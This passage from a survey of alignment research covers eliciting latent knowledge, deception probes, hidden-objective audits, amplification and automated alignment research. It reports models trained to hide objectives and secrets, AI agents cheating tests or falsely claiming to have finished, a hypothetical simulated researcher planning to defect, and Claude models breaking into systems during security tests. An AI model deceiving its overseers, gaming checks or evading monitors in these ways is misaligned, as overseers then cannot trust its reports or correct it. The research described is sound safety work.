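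The theorem doesn't determine which property training will find, so the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran experiments to find out. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly. In another test, each prompt stated whether an expert called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes identified Alice's opinion.

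This second result matters more for ELK because real data contains many people's opinions, which a model has to represent to predict text, but doesn't contain randomly inserted words. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble separating what a model knows from what a simulated character believes. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the problem of other prominent features that a probe can pick up instead of knowledge. Removing those features can help a probe find truth in a particular dataset, but the probe may still be tracking a well-informed person's opinion.

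### From easy questions to hard ones

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested something close to the ELK report's original plan to train on easy cases and hope for honesty on hard ones. They fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of questions to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentions Bob. For example, given 23 + 45 = 78, the model outputs "false" for Alice but "true" for Bob, because Bob's sums have a first digit that is one too high.

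The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions, then applied them to Bob's hard ones. They measured accuracy by AUROC, roughly the chance that a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap between probes trained on Bob's answers and probes trained on Alice's, for an AUROC of about 0.79. When the questions didn't get harder, it recovered 89%. So these models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. CCS did much worse, recovering 54% when it learned from Alice's easy questions and 15% when it learned from all the questions without labels, as its designers intended.

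Mallen and colleagues describe their work as extending the ELK approach, and present ELK as a form of scalable oversight alongside amplification and debate. The work descends directly from ELK but addresses an easier problem, because the researchers knew the correct answers and Alice's answers were always correct. A probe that had learned to predict a well-informed person's answers would therefore have scored as well as one that had learned the truth. The experiment showed that a model can retain knowledge it has been fine-tuned to misreport, but it couldn't show whether a probe behaves like a direct translator or a human simulator.

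The same month, a team at OpenAI led by Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A small model stood in for human supervisors, and a large model, the student, stood in for a system they can't fully judge. The team fine-tuned the student on the small model's error-filled labels and tested whether it would copy the errors or use its own better knowledge. For example, if the supervisor gets 60%, the student gets 75%, and it would have reached 90% with correct labels, it has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. Adding a training term that favored the student's own confident answers raised its performance close to that of GPT-3.5. For chat reward models, however, plain fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

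These results give some grounds for optimism, since the student didn't simply learn to simulate its supervisor. But a large model may find GPT-2's mistakes hard to imitate because they are so haphazard. Future models will know human mistakes thoroughly from their training data, which makes those mistakes easier to copy. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" acknowledges this difference.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page from EleutherAI, where Mallen worked, describes the problem as the lack of a sure way to recover what a system knows when it knows things people don't. Under that description, almost any method for reading a model's internal beliefs counts as work on ELK. The original problem also requires the method to work however the model is built and however alien its concepts are.

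### Hidden knowledge and hidden objectives, 2025 and 2026

Research on models that withhold information grew quickly from 2025, and much of it can be understood without the vault example. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied questions answered from memory, comparing how well models' internal states and their outputs separated right answers from wrong ones. They found that models held more factual knowledge internally than they expressed, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases a model's internal state reliably favoured the right answer, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This failure involved no human simulator and no incentive to mislead anyone.

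In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a probe to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies in their tests. The researchers still judged it too weak to be a robust defence. The work uses labelled examples of honest and dishonest statements, so it can only show that the probe recognises lies people already know to be lies.

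In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied hidden objectives, which are closer to the worry behind ELK. They trained a model to seek high ratings from the models that score it, even by exploiting those models' known flaws, and to avoid revealing this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams found it, and they also had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it questions. This is a good argument for giving auditors full access. But the successful teams relied partly on searching the training data, which contained traces of the objective in plain English. A model that had worked out its own plans might leave no such traces.

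A study the same year by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, had learned that the user was a woman and answered accordingly. The most reliable way to uncover the secret was to write the first words of the reply and let the model finish the sentence, which often revealed it and required no access to the model's internals. Tools that examine activations also helped, but usually less. An ELK solution would have to work even when the model doesn't reveal what it knows in this way. The experiment doesn't test that, because the researchers planted secrets that could be stated in a few words a person could understand.

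Another line of work uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn a model's activations into readable text. *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* applied one to a weak model that was checking an agent's behaviour for reward hacking. On some datasets, the NLA's text revealed the monitor's knowledge of cheating better than the monitor's stated verdicts did, but reading its chain of thought worked better still. The NLA could still be useful if it fails in different cases from the chain of thought. Mallen and colleagues argued in the same way that an ELK method could be useful without being more accurate than other sources. ARC's question also applies to NLAs, since fluent text about a model's thoughts could be an accurate translation or only what a reader would find plausible.

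### Heuristic arguments

ARC kept working on the worst case but no longer focused on training a reporter. In 2022, Christiano proposed looking at the reasons for a model's behaviour, an approach ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection. On ordinary nights, the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. When a thief has fooled the camera, the predictor forecasts the same picture for a different reason. If you had an explanation of the ordinary case, you could flag any input where that explanation no longer accounts for the prediction. You wouldn't need to translate the predictor's concepts, so you might not have to tell a translator from a simulator.

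Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version. They recorded their probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case differed from that pattern. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, although it was given no examples of untruthful behaviour. This is encouraging, but the detector only measures how unusual the activations are and does not explain them. An unusual but honest case could trigger it, and a careful deception that resembles normal activity could go undetected.

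ARC wanted an exact account of what an explanation is. A formal proof would do, but nobody can prove much about a large neural network. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu (2022) therefore set out to formalise heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent until someone points out a connection. Suppose a network behaves badly only if two internal conditions both hold, and each holds on one input in 1,000. Without further information, you estimate that the network behaves badly on one input in a million. If you then discover that both conditions depend on the same sensor, you raise the estimate, perhaps to nearly one in 1,000. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, a heuristic estimate can always change with new information.

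Heuristic arguments may also be useful beyond ELK, for estimating the probability of rare bad behaviour. If a model behaves badly on one in a billion inputs, a developer who tests a million will probably see no failures. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in small language models. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs likely to cause the rare output, with methods that extrapolate from the model's activations and are closer in spirit to heuristic arguments. Both did better than random testing, and importance sampling did best.

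ARC's research on heuristic arguments grew out of the vault problem. The same people worked on both and still wanted a method that works however the model thinks, but the research has moved a long way from asking a model questions. Christiano left in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government. In its 2026 founding announcement, Resolution wrote that ARC is scaling up and that the research has been producing conjectures in complexity theory that specialists in other areas might resolve. It said the agenda is framed around long-term goals, but thought some of its ideas could be combined with scalable oversight sooner. Resolution hopes to collaborate with groups like ARC, which gives it a reason to be generous, but it also judged that no non-profit working on alignment theory had so far affected how developers train frontier models.

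## Iterated amplification's bootstrapping argument in plans to automate alignment research

The Alignment Research Center wanted a method that would still work when a model knows far more than its overseers. Iterated amplification tries to prevent that gap by having each trusted model help people train one that is only slightly more capable, which then helps train the next. AI developers and safety researchers now discuss a similar plan, in which AI systems do the research needed to make their successors safe. Because each model in this plan contributes research rather than direct help with training, reasons to trust one approach may not apply to the other.

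### The induction behind amplification

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the procedure as

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

Here H is the person, A[n] is the model after n rounds, and Distil is the imitation step. The case for trusting the result works like a proof by induction, which shows that something holds for 0 and that it always passes from one number to the next:

1. A[0] is trustworthy, which people can check because it is weak.
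2. If A[n] is trustworthy, so is a person working with many copies of it, and together they are more capable than A[n] alone.
3. The team can supervise the training of A[n+1] well enough to notice when it does something for a bad reason.
4. A[n+1] also behaves well in situations that never came up in training.
5. A[n+1] keeps enough of the team's ability to be more capable than A[n].

If these conditions hold in every round, every later model can be trusted. Christiano called the condition in step 2 amplification, the one in step 3 informed oversight and the one in step 4 reliability, and he considered all three unsolved. For oversight, he wanted to let the team see inside the new model, for example by having it share weights with a second model that explains its actions. For reliability, he hoped to find the situations in which a model is most likely to behave badly, or to understand its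 internals well enough to rule out such behavior.

The induction is attractive because nobody has to align a very capable system from scratch. In Christiano's example, people trying to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200 can already have an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 to help them.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted almost every step of the bootstrapping argument. His *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) contains the criticisms, along with Christiano's replies.

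Yudkowsky began with step 2, because a system made of trustworthy parts isn't necessarily trustworthy. In John Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. The person's own preferences have no effect on the answers. Similarly, thousands of decent people who each work on one fragment for one day could carry out a harmful plan that none of them understands. Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives without writing them all out. He couldn't see how agents who start the day knowing arithmetic and learn algebra by the evening would invent it, unless they were mechanically running a smarter program.

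Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that trustworthy agents can carry out untrustworthy optimisation. But he thought misalignment came from specific optimisation pressures, so the task was to start with weak agents not subject to those pressures and combine them without introducing any. He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether thinking can be split into parts, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. Ought's experiments with people came closest to such a test, but their weak results did little to answer Yudkowsky.

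Yudkowsky also objected to amplification's reliance on imitation. It is easy to check that a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. He called this the X-and-only-X problem. Amplification excited him because a perfect imitation of a decent person would avoid this problem by having only that person's properties. However, an imitation that merely passes for human offers no protection against anything a human observer can't detect. He thought that an AI able to imitate people perfectly would already be a superintelligence, so the scheme would need a safe superintelligence before it could start.

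Christiano replied that he had never expected perfect imitation. He wanted imitations that could be much less competent than the original without becoming dangerous, and he relied on informed oversight and reliability to get them. If someone showed him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

Language models have since become good at imitating human writing without being superintelligent, which weakens the claim that the scheme can't start. This doesn't make the X-and-only-X problem less worrying, though, because researchers judge these imitations mostly by what people can see in them.

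Speed was another worry. Christiano had once suggested training a million different predictors and dropping any that proved unfaithful when tested against real people. Yudkowsky estimated that this might take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day, or about 38,000 years of one person's time. Christiano had since become pessimistic about the idea and preferred to look inside models. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed", because other developers would build something faster.

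Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the comparison with AlphaGo. Unlike amplification, AlphaGo had an outside score to correct it. Yudkowsky imagined a Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs and is repeatedly trained to match its own longer runs. Without a score for winning, this training can't detect when the network has stopped improving. Amplification has the same problem unless the people inside it would reach good answers given enough time to think. Christiano accepted this but believed that they would.

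Yudkowsky concluded that the method could not produce a powerful aligned system unless you already had an aligned superintelligence, but he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano also paid for criticism through his *Prize for probable problems*, which awarded $5,000 to Wei Dai for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) in small pieces.

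### From training a successor to researching one

In 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a more modest goal than solving alignment outright. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) describes this as an automated alignment researcher that is aligned and capable enough to make more progress than people can. Its most urgent job would be to make its successor more aligned than itself. It could be worse than people at most other things, and it wouldn't need long-term goals or internet access.

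The plan depends on evaluation being easier than generation, so that people can judge research instead of doing it. Leike's evidence included peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree more than 60% of the time, so the 77% figure is less impressive than it sounds.

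Leike acknowledged exceptions. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers can't run a piece of code because it might be dangerous, rewriting it could be easier than finding a flaw in it.

In July 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, turned the idea into a programme called Superalignment. OpenAI promised the programme a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher within four years and use it to align superintelligence step by step. It produced the weak-to-strong experiments, but OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, when both men left.

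Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) made the most detailed case for trying. He used Leike's term "alignment MVP" for AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argued that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could build the MVP first and have its help with the rest. He distinguished having an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound.

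Carlsmith wanted to automate experimental work first, because people have a good record of judging it. The automated experiments would then help improve the methods for checking conceptual work, which people can judge by little except thinking about it. Even with AI assistance, people may not be able to check this work well enough. For example, he found it hard to imagine that such assistance would let typical online gig workers judge new research in string theory. The plan could also fail if the AI systems are scheming or if developers don't give the work enough time and computing power.

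In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Joshua Clymer considered AI simulations of particular researchers. A developer could create many varied simulations of Yudkowsky, each likely to go wrong in a slightly different way, and have them find and fix one another's flaws. Clymer didn't know whether this would work. As an example of the danger, he described a simulation that does six-month tasks faithfully but plans to defect when asked to create its successor. He thought such a plan might be detectable.

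*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes the plan as a sequence much like amplification's. Copies of Agent N and people work together to align Agent N+1, then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, given the evidence. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. Agent 0 must not be scheming, and the hope is that each gap in capability is small enough for the previous agent to handle.

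### What each scheme hands over

| | Iterated amplification | Automated alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | A weak model is trustworthy | Agent 0 isn't scheming |
| What the current model supplies | Answers to a person's subquestions | Experiments, methods and safety evidence |
| What people hand over | Their judgement, which the next model learns to imitate | Research, and later much of the safety assessment |
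| Where the next model's ability comes from | The team it imitates | Whatever training makes it more capable |
| What every step must preserve | Freedom from harmful optimisation | Freedom from scheming, and people's ability to assess the research |
| Who checks the next model | A person with copies of the current model | People with Agent N, who leave more of the work to it over time |

The induction depends most on where the next model's ability comes from. In amplification, A[n+1] learns from a team more capable than itself. In plans to automate alignment research, Agent N+1 may instead gain its ability from a larger training run that does not involve Agent N. The people and agents assessing it may then be less capable than it is, and nothing in the plans keeps that gap small.

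The research plan also requires more to carry over from one step to the next. Bowkis and colleagues note that if Agent N+1 will do alignment research, assessing it must include checking whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. The chain would end at an honest agent whose work nobody could evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about undetected errors in the work of agents that aren't scheming.

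Christiano thought a tenfold slowdown would ruin amplification, because amplification was a way of training the systems that developers compete to sell. Leike's automated researcher has the advantage that it would work inside a lab, so he thought a larger overhead might not matter.

Both schemes need every step to be sound. Suppose each handover is sound with probability 0.98, provided the earlier ones were. Then ten in a row are sound with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, which leaves almost a one in five chance that at least one is unsound. To be 95% sure of all ten, you would need about 99.5% at each. The odds are worse if more capable systems are harder to assess. If the probability starts at 99% and drops by one point each time, reaching 90% at the tenth handover, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 57%.

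Taking smaller steps means more handovers, so it helps only if each one is much safer. A hundred handovers that are each 99.8% likely to be safe have about an 82% chance of all being safe, the same as ten at 98%. People might discover a bad handover and retrain the model before going on. The risks may also be linked. If the only danger is one shared assumption that is either right or wrong at every step, ten handovers are as safe as one, at 98%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the safety assessment in Bowkis and colleagues' scheme is an attempt to estimate them one at a time.

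### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic began testing parts of the plan in 2026. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April, tested whether language models could help align themselves by having Claude look for better ways to use weak models as teachers for stronger ones. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* covered a broader task, in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information.

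Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and shared its score with the other agents. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

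A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten faults, and the top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held for models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

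For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. But Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so the averages understate how good the best human proposal was.

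The human researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't compare the two results directly. They take them as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones.

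The check on general abilities was also loose, since a model could lose about 11 points on a benchmark and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

In a further experiment, closer to a real handover, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Anthropic wrote that it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The score came from Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. Sonnet 5 was optimising this score, so the result was not independently tested, unlike those of the main experiments.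 The two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 156 and 158, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger gaps.

People chose the faults and the tests, and software measured success. The plan should work best on this kind of alignment research, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The experiment also shows how quickly AI takes over the checking. In the main study, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, and ran and graded the Petri audits. Another Claude model monitored the work and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of them became a reported method, but the count would not reveal a blind spot that the AI researcher and the monitor share.

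The bootstrapping argument fails at the first step if auditors miss faults in the starting model, and recent events suggest that they can. In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during badly configured security tests. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that reliably finding the most concerning behaviour before release remains hard.

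### How much the plan owes to amplification

The people behind the research plan knew amplification well. Leike thanked Christiano for discussions and feedback, and Irving is an author of the Agent N paper. Leike wrote that some people count recursive reward modelling, the method he favoured, as a form of iterated amplification, where an AI assistant provides the amplification and training on human feedback provides the distillation. But he noted that most people use the name for the version based on imitation. He considered that version a different algorithm with different drawbacks, because it doesn't exploit the fact that judging work is easier than producing it.

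Later work gives amplification a smaller role. Bowkis and colleagues say that Carlsmith, Clymer and Leike inspired their version of the plan, and they cite the 2018 amplification paper only for one of several oversight methods. Chen and colleagues trace the idea of automating alignment research to Leike and Sutskever.

The basic idea is also much older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as the machine would explain how to control it. From 2013, MIRI studied "tiling agents", asking when a reasoning system can trust a successor at least as powerful as itself. Christiano knew that work and thought it less promising than working on the problem directly. Amplification's main contribution was to tie the idea to a training procedure and specify the conditions that must hold in each round.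 Those conditions are still a useful test of the research plan, but the documents don't show that its designers derived the plan from them.

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company that releases open models, makes the clearest claim to use iterated amplification. In *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), the company says it trained five models, based on Llama and Qwen, with iterated distillation and amplification, which it calls an alignment strategy. The blog Clay-Atlas (2025) links the method to the 2018 amplification paper.

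Unlike that paper, Deep Cogito describes amplification as spending more computation, for example by letting the model reason at length, check its answer or sample several answers. Distillation then trains the model to reach the better result directly. The company describes no person taking part in each round, so the recursion becomes A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(A[n])), without H. Its reported results are on capability benchmarks such as coding and tool use. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) restates the method as "iterative policy improvement" modelled on AlphaGo, and reports that its largest model's reasoning chains are 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek's R1.

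Without the human H, nothing in the loop carries human judgement from one round to the next, so the argument for trusting the result no longer applies. Deep Cogito says it uses the method in every domain, including those where answers can't be verified. In those domains the method resembles Yudkowsky's Go network, which trains on its own longer runs with no outside score. The capability gains may still be real, but the European Open Source AI Index found neither training code nor a peer-reviewed paper for the company's October 2025 model, so outsiders can't tell how much the method contributed to them.

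## Checking research, proofs and explanations produced by AI

Plans to use each generation of AI to align the next require someone to judge the research that AI systems write. Barnes and Christiano found that a long argument can contain a flaw that nobody can locate, and so can a research paper. AI-written work can also mislead people who have found nothing wrong with any part of it. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but no comparable test exists for most research or for a model's explanation of why it reached a conclusion.

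### Research tasks without a reliable judge

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success and answers that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though people may still judge them well. For example, people can tell whether a photo contains a bus without being able to define what a bus looks like. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, and calls these tasks hard-to-supervise.

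Alignment research produces many results that are hard to check because researchers can't measure what they care about. A team can run a benchmark to see whether a model writes better code, but it can't deploy a very capable model somewhere dangerous to see whether it would betray its users. The team has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then judge how well good results on these substitutes predict the real system's behavior. If an AI agent makes that judgement, rewarding it for human approval doesn't help if people tend to get such judgements wrong.

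Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing usually corrects such errors of judgement, but in alignment the correction might come too late, after a developer had deployed a dangerous system because of an overoptimistic assessment.

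Human researchers also make undetected errors, so the paper has to show that AI errors would be harder to find. One reason is optimisation pressure, since training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI mistakes may also look unfamiliar. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A careful reviewer could catch that, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, and few reviewers would look for those. The volume of AI research would also put reviewers under pressure to read quickly, and some of it may rely on concepts that people don't have.

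The first of these reasons has the best evidence, since Kenton and colleagues found that a model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. The others are predictions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models behave worse on harder tasks. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The developers reported these figures themselves, so this behavior was detected.

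### Ten studies with one assumption

Suppose Agent N writes ten papers, each finding that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, and each paper has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if the 10% comes from an assumption that all ten papers share, such as a theory of how a model's trained character governs its behaviour, then all ten are misleading if the theory is false. The chance of that is still 10%, and an eleventh paper based on the same theory won't reduce it. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case, without the numbers.

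Suppose you start at even odds that an agent is scheming, and that a sound study always gives a reassuring result for an honest agent and does so half the time for a scheming one. Ten independent reassuring results would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the evidence is worthless, because the theory the studies share is false and they would give reassuring results either way. The same ten results then lower the chance of scheming only to about 9%.

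Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internals. Others are harder to spot, such as those that come from the agents' common weights and training data or from biases the human reviewers share. Comparing papers two at a time isn't enough, because three methods can be related even when every pair is independent. Suppose each method fails half the time, and the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both work. All three then fail together a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if they were fully independent. A developer could ask an agent to pick a few key papers so that there is less to combine, but would then depend on the agent's choice.

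In the aggregation problem, every paper may be right about its own results and report its uncertainty honestly, and the error is treating the papers as independent. Searching the papers for mistakes would find nothing, but a critic who knew about the shared theory could explain the error in one sentence. This differs from obfuscation, in which a hidden false step ruins the conclusion. The file name that gives away a test is another kind of problem. Anyone can see it once a critic points it out, so training critics should help with mistakes like it.

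Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling, in their current form, can handle safety assessments. Splitting up an assessment leaves questions that experts may also disagree about, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to Agent N+1. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true. The answers are also hard to combine. Debate usually relies on deductive arguments, in which the conclusion follows if the subclaims hold, but each part of a safety assessment yields a probability, and the total depends on how those probabilities are related.

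Prover-estimator debate comes closest to dealing with this, because Bob has to say how likely Alice's subclaims are in combination. But Alice can challenge his estimate for only one subclaim at a time. If Bob says that ten studies, each 90% likely to be sound, would all fail together, no later round tests that claim. So an honest Alice whose ten studies are independent can't get credit for their independence.

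One remedy the paper suggests is to borrow from forecasting and safety engineering, where people already map which pieces of evidence depend on which. Another is "compactification", in which an agent periodically writes a few new studies meant to capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the old ones, and its accuracy determines the new studies' score. People would have much less to read, but if every old study relied on the same false theory, new studies that also relied on it would predict the old conclusions very well.

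The paper is directly linked to debate because Irving and Pfau both work on debate. Bowkis and colleagues trace the problem of correlated uncertainty to Christiano's "Learning the prior", the proposal that grew out of the obfuscated arguments work. Statisticians knew long before then that correlated evidence is weaker than independent evidence.

### Experts grade AI papers on their own questions

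*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI-written research looks to people who know the subject. The team took the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when data has drifted beyond what a model for tables can handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credits and access to graphics processors to write its own paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers.

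They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. Viet Nguyen, an author of the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

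The agents also had AI reviewers. One, a subagent that saw only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but it listed the most damaging ones among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

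None of this looks like obfuscation. The human experts easily identified the flaws, and the AI reviewers found many of them too. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant cheating. In five cases a subagent invented or misreported a result, and the agent in charge noticed each time. But a test on two bad papers reveals little about the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues, a wrong paper that experts would accept. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that, because both papers deserved rejection, they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or would reject anything.

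The sample is tiny. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, which they disclose. In a repeat of the tables question, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

Leike's case for automated alignment research depends on research being easier to judge than to produce. The reviews in this experiment partly support him, because AI reviewers of the papers found faults that the agents could not fix. Kirgis and colleagues think that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning. Training against such a reviewer would also teach agents to write papers with faults it misses, so it would have to stay reliable as they learned to do this.

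The experiment's human results give Leike's argument less support. The people who graded the papers did so quickly only because they had already spent months answering the same questions themselves. Ordinary reviewers are also less consistent than the NeurIPS agreement rate that Leike cited suggests. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review process had been rerun.

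Leike's argument should hold best for the experimental work that Carlsmith wanted to automate first, and worst for conceptual work. The evidence from 2026 fits this fairly well. Anthropic's agents beat human proposals when software measured success on a benchmark, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed when they had to decide what counted as an answer.

Bowkis and colleagues would not assume that experiments are easy to check, though. Even a seemingly well-defined experiment, such as an automated search for bad behaviour in a model, requires someone to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model did. Judging research can also be easier than producing it and still not be reliable enough. A reviewer who needs a hundredth of the author's time but misses one serious error in five would be useful at a conference but too unreliable to guard against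 deploying a dangerous system.

### What a formal proof settles

Leike's claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it should hold best in mathematics, since a proof contains everything needed to check it. But checking a proof written in ordinary prose takes expertise. In *Gödel Test* (2025), Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi gave GPT-5 five simple, unproved conjectures in optimisation. It produced nearly correct proofs on the three easier ones, and on one of these it found a valid result that refuted Feldman and Karbasi's own conjecture. It failed on a problem that required combining ideas from two papers. On the last problem it proposed the algorithm they had in mind, but its analysis was wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models write compelling but false proofs.

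In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems and wrote, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. An alternative is to write the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, so you don't have to trust the author or understand the argument. An obfuscated argument can't get through, because the kernel checks every step and doesn't have to pick out the suspicious one. Lean therefore covers the case that later debate protocols handle worst, a long proof in which every step is necessary.

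A Lean proof may still contain an axiom that assumes the answer, or a gap marked "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning. A reader can find both quickly by having Lean list the axioms the proof uses. It is harder to be sure that the formal statement means what people think it means.

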